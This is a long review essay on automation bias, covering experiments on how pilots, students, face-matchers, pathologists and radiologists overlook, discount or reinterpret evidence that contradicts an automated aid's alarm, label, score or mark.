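Teaching operators to trust a system only as much as its reliability justifies, the usual remedy for automation bias, will help only to the extent that trust causes the bias. Trust is a prominent factor across the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti review, published between 2015 and April 2025 with 19,774 participants in total. But in the study that measured its influence most directly, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in how much 223 dermatologists relied on a program.

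The effort of checking also explains some automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In a study of 93 people selecting job candidates, those who checked a program's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. They checked less when the display combined everything into a single matching score, although their decisions did not get worse. A one-word alarm gives operators even less to examine than a single score.

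A heavy workload also tends to increase reliance on wrong advice, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed. In one of the reviewed experiments, people with less time to make a final decision stuck more closely to the AI's suggestion, except when the task required spatial reasoning. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites one earlier experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. People in a hurry may accept the machine's answer to save time, or may not bother to consult it.

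Alberdi and colleagues describe how an aid can cause errors even when no one defers to it. If designers set the aid to miss very little, it raises more false alarms, and the operator spends time and concentration working out why each one appeared. The operator then searches the rest of the scene less well and may miss a real event there. This looks like overreliance to a manager reading the log, because the operator found only what the machine had flagged. Telling the operator to be more sceptical would make the problem worse, because they would spend even longer on each false alarm.

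The order in which people see information also affects their judgement. In one study, people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, where a first figure or opinion pulls later judgements towards it. In another of the reviewed studies, doctors who saw the AI's advice first made more accurate diagnoses overall, but wrong advice also influenced them more. An operator monitoring dozens of cameras will nearly always see an alarm's label before judging the scene.

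First impressions of a system also affect how much people rely on it. In an experiment with 116 people, those who first saw an AI do what it was good at relied on it more and made more errors. Those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A security team that tests a new gun detector on clear pictures of rifles may therefore come to expect too much of it.

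Professional experience gives the most consistent protection against automation bias in Romeo and Conti's review, though the protection is far from complete. When an automated diagnosis of a heart trace was wrong, the accuracy of doctors training in cardiology fell from 85% to 42%, and that of other doctors fell from 86% to 27%. Knowledge of AI has a less obvious effect. Among 9,000 people identifying aircraft, those who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most used it best. A short introductory course could conceivably move someone from rejecting AI advice to relying on it too much.

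How common the bias is among working professionals remains uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers for small tasks and so gives them good reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review also found none, and reported that people mainly followed advice they already agreed with. But experts can still be seriously misled, as the doctors reading heart traces were. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a pooled analysis of medical studies in which wrong advice from software made an incorrect decision 26% more likely, a much smaller effect than in the worst individual results.

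The usual way of measuring the bias adds to the uncertainty. Most of the experiments that Romeo and Conti review count how often people agree with an AI when it is wrong. Some of those people would have made the same mistake without the AI, perhaps because the picture was unclear, and estimating how many requires a comparison with unaided people. Counting agreement also doesn't show how people reached their answers. In the flight task, Skitka's team recorded a commission error whenever a student followed a false instruction from the aid, whether the student had ignored the gauge or looked at it.

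## How contrary evidence gets lost

How to prevent commission errors depends on whether people overlook the contrary evidence or see it and follow the aid anyway. In the flight task, moving the gauge next to the aid's message might have helped a student who never looked at the gauge, but it would have done little for one who had read it and disregarded the reading.

A supervisor might stop the trains because her iPad displays "person on track", even though the live camera feed shows a plastic bag. Perhaps she never opened the feed, a mistake Skitka calls short-circuited analysis. Perhaps she saw the bag but assumed the software had detected somebody she couldn't see. That would be discounting, which means noticing contrary evidence but giving it too little weight. Or she may have looked at the bag and seen a crouching child. That would be assimilation, which means perceiving or remembering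 ambiguous evidence as agreeing with the label.

The three explanations make different predictions about where she looks, what she can report afterwards, and how much it would help to put the feed in front of her:

| Explanation | Where she looks | What she remembers | Effect of putting the feed in front of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checked | Not at the feed | Nothing from the feed | Large |
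| Discounted | At the feed, probably for longer than usual | A bag | Small, because she has already seen it |
| Assimilated | At the feed, for about the usual time | A child | Small, unless the picture also becomes clearer |

Real cases are harder to classify, because a supervisor who never looked at the camera feed may later fill the gap in her memory with what she would expect to have seen, and people can look at a picture without taking it in. Discounting, like complacency, can only be judged against a standard. If the camera has a blind spot, she is right to give the feed less weight, so researchers who want to test for discounting have to know how reliable each source is.

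### Students who already had the gauge reading

After the flight experiments, Skitka's team wrote three stories that told students what the gauges showed and how reliable each source was. The text gave the readings, so no student could miss them. If students still favoured the computer, they would have to be discounting the gauges. Otherwise, people in the flight task had probably obeyed the computer because they hadn't checked the gauges.

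In the first story, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices between the engines, which varied in the accuracy of the computer (50%, 80% or 90%), the accuracy of the gauges (the same three values) and the distance to the nearest airport (close or far). Skitka's report gives the top accuracy as 99% in some places. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so a group with no preference would average zero.

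The average was 0.01. Given the number of students and the spread of their scores, the true average is unlikely to be above about 0.09. An average of 0.09 would mean that students followed the computer in 55% of choices instead of 50%. Most students followed the more reliable source, which is also the right choice under Bayes' rule if the two engines were equally likely to be the damaged one.

But the most common individual scores were −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some people prefer gauges and others prefer computers. The preference may have been slight. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and chose the computer whenever the two were equally reliable, would have followed the computer in 12 of the 18 choices and scored +0.33. Students could therefore have reached either common score without ever choosing the less reliable source.

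The second story put 69 students in a new car late at night. For half of them, a computerised voice warned that the engine had no oil pressure and told them to stop at once, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the fault and the computer found nothing wrong. The average was −0.01. In the third story, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor. Either the computer or the gauges indicated that the core was overheating, while the other showed no fault. The average was 0.04. Both averages were too close to zero to count as a preference for the computer.

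### A preference for doing something

The reactor average hides students' strong preference for whichever source called for a shutdown. They followed that source in a little over two-thirds of their choices, averaging 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did.

Skitka's team suspected that students in the flight task may have obeyed the aid's false instructions because they preferred acting to waiting, not because they trusted a computer more than a gauge. The aid told them to press a button, while the gauges generally implied that they should do nothing or press a different one. Algorithmic alarms create the same imbalance, because the label "weapon" calls for a response and a picture of a bag of crisps doesn't.

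Skitka calls this preference an action bias, but some of it looks like prudence. The students in the car tended to stop in a safe neighbourhood, even when the warning came from the less reliable source. The tendency disappeared in an unsafe neighbourhood. In the reactor story, the preference was stronger when an overheating core could release radioactivity than when it threatened nobody's health.

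Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and look normal. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 31% that the core is overheating. Many people would accept cutting off electricity to thousands of people for hours to avoid a 31% chance of a radioactive leak. If overheating had only a 1% chance beforehand, the probability would fall below 0.5% and the decision would be harder. The story didn't give students that base rate, so nobody can tell how many of their shutdowns were mistakes. But students still leaned towards a shutdown when overheating posed no danger to health, which is better evidence of a bias.

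An operator may discount contrary evidence because of what the alarm is about, whether or not a computer raised the alarm. For example, a guard may recognise that an object is probably a packet of crisps and still call the police in case it isn't.

### What the percentages left out

The stories fairly tested how people weigh a gauge and a computer that are each right 80% of the time, and people did not give the gauge less weight. But operators at work rarely have such figures. A school guard who receives the label "weapon" may assume that the software is right 99% of the time and her own reading of a blurred picture 80% of the time. If the software is less reliable than she assumes, she will discount what she sees too heavily. Skitka's team could not have observed this kind of discounting, because the students didn't have to estimate how reliable anything was.

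The format also made the comparison unusually easy. Students read two percentages side by side, made 18 similar choices and had nothing else to do. Little besides the percentages changed between choices, so an attentive student would have had reason to think the exercise was about them. Students were also told that the gauges were normal and had no picture or needle to misread, so the stories provide no evidence about assimilation.

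Skitka concludes that people obey false instructions mainly because they don't look for other evidence, though she acknowledges that real work seldom gives all the evidence equal prominence. The flight task offers some support for her conclusion. The students knew the gauges were accurate, so they had no good reason to discount them, and if they had been watching the gauges closely, they would have noticed more of the events that the aid failed to announce.

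A later flight experiment by Skitka's team counts against this view. Half of the 144 students saw the word "Verify" added to the aid's instructions, but those students followed just as many false instructions as the rest. Forgetting to check can't have been the main problem, or the reminder should have helped. The students may have ignored the word, or they may have glanced at the gauges without taking in what they showed.

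### The wrong engine and the false fire

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) tested professional pilots, who have far more practice than students at reading gauges and know what an engine fire looks like. Airline crews in a flight simulator faced an engine emergency that later became the model for Skitka's airliner story. The automated systems indicated severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Of the crews with an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's state automatically, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of the crews with a paper checklist.

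The paper checklist may have protected crews by making them read the instruments themselves, which would fit the explanation that crews with the electronic checklist never checked them. But the percentages could also be the same if every crew read the instruments and those with the electronic checklist gave the readings less weight. Simulator studies of professional crews also tend to be small, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

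In a later experiment, reported in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots more about their reasons. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the trip, the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots during preparation that five other indicators could confirm a fire. None did, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

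In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Yet they had shut the engine down on the message alone, and many didn't realise it. When they explained their decision, 67% recalled at least one supporting sign that had not been there. The researchers called this "phantom memory".

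Mosier's later article, *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), explains phantom memory as "false coherence", a tendency to see what one expects instead of what is there. She suggests that experience can make this worse, because a pilot who knows the usual signs of a fire also knows what to expect. On this account, the pilots interpreted the instruments to fit the warning, even though each instrument showed a normal engine.

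Phantom memories can also form in pilots who never looked for other signs. A pilot who shuts down an engine because of one message, and later has to explain why, thinks of himself as careful and knows that a careful pilot would have checked for other signs. He also knows what those signs are, because the researchers listed them before the flight. That knowledge alone could lead him to form a sincere but false memory of a second indicator. Because he filled out the questionnaire after the flight, his answers can't show whether he misread the instruments at the time or filled in the gap later.

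An operator who tells an investigator that he saw smoke, or a gun, may be honest and still be describing what the alarm led him to expect. His answer is weak evidence that he checked the alarm. To find out whether he did, researchers need a record made during the task, or at least need to question him before he has had time to reconstruct the event.

### Recording what operators open

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used a task that records which information participants check. Participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule, which keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until something breaks. An automated aid then names the fault, such as a leaking valve, and the participant has to order the right repair. Tank levels, flow readings and graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. Each click opens one of them for ten seconds, and the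 program logs it.

In two studies that Bahner, Manzey and others published in 2008, the aid eventually named the wrong fault, and 21% of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis in one study and 75% in the other. These people generally hadn't opened all the readings they needed, especially if the aid had never failed during their training. Only a minority of the participants who had opened them all made the error. Up to this point, the logs supported Skitka's view that people act on false alarms because they don't check.

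Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, then obtained a different result. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault without help. The other three had an aid that named the fault, and in two of these groups it also recommended the response or carried it out. All the students had hours of training and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told those with an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

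On average, the students with an aid opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to check its diagnoses, and this figure did not fall as the session went on. They stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, which saved time without reducing accuracy. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so it was not unusually hard to recognise.

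Seven of the 18 had skipped at least part of the necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong but still ordered the wrong repair.

Skitka concluded that designers could reduce errors by making other evidence as noticeable as the computer's message, since people did not seem to discount that evidence. But the 11 students had opened the contrary readings on their own screens, one at a time, and doing so had not helped them.

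### Looking without seeing

The logs also recorded how long each student spent on each reading. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply compared with earlier faults, as people do when something doesn't fit. Those who accepted it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues inferred that many of them had opened the right readings without taking them in, an effect they call "looking-but-not-seeing". They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

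The researchers thought it less likely that the students had noticed the contradictory readings and discounted them, because a student who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it. They also doubted that the students had misinterpreted the readings to fit the aid's diagnosis, since the students knew the system well and the readings clearly contradicted the aid.

Neither argument is decisive. A student who expects a low flow and carelessly reads the number as low has no reason to pause, so a steady pace fits assimilation as well as inattention. A click shows only that a reading was on the screen, and the student may have been looking at another part of the screen. The researchers did not regard the result as conclusive and ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students to examine it.

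This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked which fault the aid had named, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to one another. They used the answers and the logs to sort the students who had accepted the wrong diagnosis into three groups. Some hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Others had opened them but couldn't report what the readings showed. The rest could describe the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway.

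Manzey and colleagues concluded that all three can lead people to accept a wrong diagnosis. So discounting does occur, even though Skitka's stories gave no sign of it. The students in Manzey's task had no percentages to compare, so they had to judge whether the aid or their own reading of the system was more likely to be wrong. As novices, they had some reason to doubt themselves.

The researchers questioned the students immediately, so the students had much less time than the pilots to construct a phantom memory. The method still can't fully separate inattention from assimilation. A student who misread a blocked valve as open couldn't have reported the contradiction either, and might have ended up in the same group as a student who had taken in nothing.

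### Which explanation applies when

Operators are most likely to skip the check when it takes effort or time. In Manzey's first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults they could verify with two readings, but 91.1% for faults that also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid made the repair automatically were the most likely to skip these interventions. Time pressure had a similar effect on professional pilots in a 2007 experiment that Mosier describes, where they had to diagnose problems from indicators that sometimes disagreed. The pilots generally took longer and checked more when the indicators conflicted, but when they had to hurry, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. If a station supervisor misses contrary evidence while answering passengers' questions,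 the first explanation to consider is therefore that they never checked. Putting the live feed beside the alarm should help.

People are more likely to look at contrary evidence without noticing it when checking has become routine. The students in Manzey's first experiment had confirmed 18 correct diagnoses in a row, and some may have kept clicking after they stopped expecting to find anything. Experienced professionals can also miss what they look at. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter and others (2007) in which pilots looked at the indicator for their autopilot's mode and still made errors about which mode was active. If operators were required to open the image before confirming an alarm, they could open every image without much improving their judgement.

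An operator can discount contrary evidence only if she has understood it. Discounting is most plausible when she believes that the system can detect things she can't, or when ignoring a real event would be disastrous. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which an aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wings or on the tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than they did with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They could feel the aircraft move without looking anything up, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, or mistook the movements for signs of the kind of icing it had named.

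Assimilation is possible only when a person can read the evidence in more than one way. Mosier gives an example from January 1992, when an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg. Investigators believe that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the flight computer was in a different mode, in which the same setting, "−33", commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The number on the display looked right to anyone who expected an angle. The pilots' own plan was enough to make them read it that way, without a misleading alarm. A label on a screen can shape how a person reads a picture in the same way.

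Many algorithmic alarms now include the evidence. A guard who opens a gun alert sees the flagged object in the same message, so she is less likely than a busy pilot to miss the evidence by failing to check it. But that evidence can be more ambiguous than the gauges in Skitka's experiments, which were either in the red zone or not. The object may be a few dark pixels in a student's hand, which the guard could interpret as a gun or as something harmless.

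## How a label changes the reading of an ambiguous picture

A guard looking at a few dark pixels must judge the picture itself because she has no gauge to check. An officer comparing two faces and a radiologist examining a faint shadow on a scan must do the same. Such judgements depend on how well a person can tell one kind of case from the other and how much evidence she wants before saying yes. A label could affect either. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, measures the two separately.

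### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an officer decides whether pairs of photographs show the same person. Matching pairs look more alike to her on average, but some non-matching pairs look more alike than some matching ones, because strangers can resemble each other and one face can look quite different in two photographs. She says "match" whenever the likeness she perceives exceeds a cutoff, called her criterion. Her sensitivity is how far apart matching and non-matching pairs are, on average, in perceived likeness, and it stays the same wherever she puts the cutoff.

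Both quantities can be calculated from her hit rate H, the share of matching pairs she calls matches, and her false-alarm rate F, the share of non-matching pairs she calls matches:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Here d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive c means a person leans towards "no", and a negative c means they lean towards "yes".

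Say the officer starts with 70% hits and 20% false alarms. Since z(70%) is 0.524 and z(20%) is −0.842, her d′ is 1.37 and her c is 0.16. Then a program adds the label "match" to every pair, and her rates rise to 81% and 31%. Her d′ is still 1.37, but her c has fallen to −0.19, which is a criterion shift. In 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs, she used to say "match" 90 times and now says it 112 times, but she is right about 150 of the 200 pairs in both cases.

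Her "match" has also become weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio has fallen from 3.5 (70 ÷ 20) to 2.6 (81 ÷ 31). A colleague who treats her agreement as independent confirmation of the program will therefore overestimate how much her agreement adds to the evidence.

A criterion shift can be justified. Under Bayes' rule, the officer should accept a match on less evidence when the label is usually right. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the ideal shift is the natural logarithm of the label's likelihood ratio, divided by d′. Her shift of 0.35 would suit a label with a ratio of about 1.6, for instance from a program that is right 62% of the time. That shift is far too small if the program is right 95% of the time, and she shouldn't shift at all if its labels are random.

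d′ and c alone also can't show whether the label lowered her standard or changed her perception. She may see the same likeness as before but require less of it, or the label may make every pair look a little more alike to her, which would be assimilation. Hits and false alarms would rise together in either case.

### Face pairs with a verdict attached

In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann found that people comparing faces tended to follow the words "same" or "different" on the screen, even when told to ignore them. They suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces. If so, labels should reduce sensitivity. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin tested this prediction with 376 volunteers in Maryland.

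Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, without a time limit, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the pair showed different people to "absolutely certain" that it showed the same person. A control group saw only the faces. The others saw a label beside each pair, either "same person" on green or "different people" on orange, and read that it came from a computer or a human reviewer. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labeled "same person" and the other half saw it labeled "different people", so the labels contained no information about the faces. The researchers left out 33 volunteers who had failed to match or tell apart celebrities.

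| Label | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels moved the criterion in the expected direction, and the differences in d′ were small enough to be due to chance. This is evidence against the attention explanation, although d′ was lowest with the label "same person" and a slight loss of sensitivity remains possible. The average rating differed by only 0.39 of a step on the response scale between the two labels. The abstract describes the effect as a full step, which is true around the middle of the scale, where a label could turn "I am not sure" into "somewhat certain".

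The volunteers gave the labels about as much weight as the formula for the ideal shift gives a source that is right 54% of the time. This was a little too much, since the labels were right half the time, but the volunteers couldn't have known that. A good modern algorithm would warrant far more weight.

The supposed source of the label also made little difference. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised false alarms by 8.7 percentage points when the volunteers believed a computer had made the decision and by 8.3 points when they believed a person had. Yet 18% of those asked distrusted other people's ability to identify a face, while only 8% distrusted a computer's. At least in this task, people responded to the label itself rather than to any special authority of machines.

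Labels from a working system do carry information, and a later experiment tested how people use it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair disappeared, participants judged whether the faces matched. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own.

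Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. Sensitivity rose too, as it should when people receive useful information. But anyone who had simply copied the system would have scored 92.3%, so on average participants gave it too little weight. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell, by 31% of its initial level after ten-second views and by about 45% after shorter ones. (With so few errors, the researchers couldn't establish that time pressure made this worse.)

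People who were unsure changed their answers most. When participants had started with a guess, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of the pairs it got wrong. When they had started with "definitely", they switched on 6.7% of the pairs in both cases. Participants evidently used their own confidence to decide when to defer to the system, and had little sense of when it was mistaken. Since the faces had already gone, the system's answer could only have affected how participants remembered them or what they were willing to conclude, not where they looked.

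Labels seem to matter more when the picture is less clear, though the evidence is mixed. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that an algorithm's verdict moved people's ratings further when masks covered part of the faces. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), participants compared faces after learning the verdict of a fictional "super-recogniser", a person with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. The verdict biased their accuracy and confidence, and clearer video did not significantly reduce the effect on accuracy. Participants who were good at recognising faces were no less affected than the rest.

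### A number as an anchor

The labels "match" and "no match" have no intermediate values, but many programs also display a numerical score. In the classic demonstrations of anchoring, from the 1970s, people's estimates shifted towards an irrelevant number. A program's score is relevant, so it can be sensible for operators to adjust their judgement towards it, but it is hard to know how far.

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports an experiment with 28 pathology specialists, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task, this time seeing a real AI program's predictions and the cells it had detected. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

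The final estimates fitted a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on the specialist's own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the program's. A specialist who would estimate 20% alone and saw a prediction of 40% would end up at about 29%. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so seeing the prediction would have changed whether the sample qualified. The program's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

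The specialists' weight of 0.44 was about right, rather than a bias, if their estimates and the program's were independent and equally good, because such estimates deserve equal weight. The program's help also reduced their average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the specialists still moved towards predictions that were worse than their own first estimates, though less far, and they couldn't reliably tell which predictions to disregard.

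The estimates came closer to the truth on average, but the result looks less favourable at the 25% limit. In 67 of the 560 judgements, a specialist's estimate moved across the limit to the program's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 judgements and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all judgements. Some of the 38 might have happened anyway, because specialists' estimates vary when they repeat a task, and nobody repeated this one without the program.

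Confidence scores can also affect how closely a face seems to match without affecting whom people choose. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a photograph of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent, whom a program had supposedly found. The candidates carried confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which had nothing to do with their faces. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their resemblance to the robber at 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20 respectively. But the 110 people who then picked a candidate chose the three almost equally often.

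People's ratings changed but their choices didn't, which is hard to explain as a lower standard for saying yes and fits the idea that the scores made faces look more alike. But the first face always had the score of 98 and the last always had 84, so people may just have rated the first face higher. In a second task, the candidates came with brief biographical details instead of scores. Of those who chose someone, 51% picked the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, about twice the share who picked either of the others. The robber and candidates were white in the first task and black in the second, so the researchers couldn't tell whether biographical details influence people more than scores do.

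### A category and the features that go with it

A category label suggests what to look for in a picture, and an operator cannot average "harmless" and "weapon" as they could two numbers. A guard who reads "weapon" will look for a barrel, a grip or a hand closed around something, and a blurred bag of crisps may show enough of these features to seem to confirm the label. A radiologist who reads "suspicious" will likewise think of irregular edges and clusters of calcium specks.

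Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how suggested categories affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

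| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The mammograms in the two columns were also different. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that its high error rate limits what the figures can show about practice. Despite these limits, experience clearly reduced the effect in this study without removing it.

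Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. They may have looked for features to justify it and found some, or they may simply have copied it. The grades alone don't show which. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings after seeing a program's output. Of those who changed the category, some said the program had pointed out something they had overlooked, some said they trusted it more than themselves, and others had another reason or an unclear one. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said that they trusted the program. These answers suggest that trainees sometimes look again and sometimes defer, although people can be wrong about their own reasons.

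### A box around part of the picture

A coloured frame can influence a viewer even without words, by drawing the eye to one place. This helps if the important thing is there and hinders if it is somewhere else. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) separates two stages at which this can matter: search, when the viewer has to notice a feature, and decision, when she has to judge what it is.

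Early computer-aided detection (CAD) software for breast screening, from around the turn of the century, was meant only to help radiologists search mammograms. It marked places to examine and left the judgement to the radiologist. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, checked whether people used it that way. They went back to a British trial in which 50 film readers had judged the same mammograms with and without marks, and they entered 2,889 paper reports on 59 cancer cases into a database, spot by spot.

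A false mark made readers 12.3 percentage points more likely to record the spot and 4.9 points more likely to call it suspicious. A correct mark raised both figures by 2.8 points. The original trial had found no overall effect because the good and bad effects of the marks cancelled out, not because readers ignored them.

The researchers concluded that readers were also using the marks as a diagnosis. The figures are suggestive but don't prove it, because a reader who examines more spots will mistake some of them for cancer even if the marks don't affect her judgement. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* has more direct evidence from one of its experiments, in which people were more likely to find a cancer and then classify it as benign when an incorrect mark was present. The same laboratory has replicated that result in some experiments but not in others.

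In the spot-by-spot analysis, about 13.5% of the decisions to call back a woman with cancer rested on the wrong part of the image. Anyone who counted only the final decisions would have credited the reader with seeing the cancer. This happened equally often with and without the program's marks, so the program didn't cause it.

*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008) reports that readers recalled more cases when the marks were larger, even among 861 normal cases. The size of the mark may have swayed the readers, but larger marks may also have surrounded larger, odder-looking features that would have worried them anyway.

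The effect persists with today's better programs. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine doctors examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The doctors read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program's marks and once without. Half of the scans contained a false mark, typically on a harmless loop or branch of a blood vessel.

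The three least experienced doctors rated these places as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the program and in 7 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without the program and 21 times with it. Among the three board-certified radiologists, the number of "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the three specialists in neuroradiology, it stayed at 19.

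Together, the nine doctors found 97% of the aneurysms with the program and 88% without it. With the program, they wrongly reported aneurysms no more often and finished in about three-quarters of the time. The beginners gained most, going from 69% to 100%, although their false positives also seemed to increase. Experience protected people much better here than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but nine readers are too few to settle how experience matters.

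The doctors' comments suggest that some of their caution had little to do with what they saw. Two felt they would have to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A doctor in that position knowingly shifts her criterion, because it would be difficult to defend missing an aneurysm that the software had flagged.

### When nothing is marked

If people know that a program marks what is suspicious, the absence of marks is also a label, meaning "nothing here". *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) showed how strong this label could be, although the study was designed to estimate how often readers err when the program errs. The study used 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The program had missed 20 of the cancers, putting no marks on nine of those cases and marks only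 in the wrong places on the other 11.

Twenty readers judged the cases with the program's marks. They did so badly that the researchers suspected the cancers might be impossible to see, so the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers without the marks.

| Cases | Correct decisions without marks | Correct decisions with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
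| Cancer, no mark | 46% | 21% |
| Normal, marked | 87% | 92% |
| Normal, no mark | 88% | 94% |

Detection fell by more than half for the unmarked cancers and by less for those with marks in the wrong place, perhaps because any mark encouraged people to keep looking. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible, but even without them, detection of unmarked cancers fell from 54% to 33%.

Readers also cleared more of the normal cases, as expected from a criterion shift towards "no". For the unmarked cases, the formulas give a c of 0.64 without the program and 1.18 with it. Sensitivity also appears to fall, from a d′ of 1.07 to 0.75. That would fit readers cutting short their search of an unmarked image, though nine cancers are too few to be sure.

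The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The 2008 analysis compared each reader's results with and without the program and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to record an unmarked cancer feature when they were using the program. *The message matters* (2024) also reports that, in several laboratory studies, people missed more cancers when a program failed to highlight them than when they had no program.

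The readers in the 2004 study had good reason to trust the absence of a mark. They all knew the program from the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included only one or two cancers among some 7 to 13 unmarked cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the absence of a mark was now a much less reliable sign that a case was healthy. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them believed the program had missed its usual share of cancers, and five had found its marks more useful than before.

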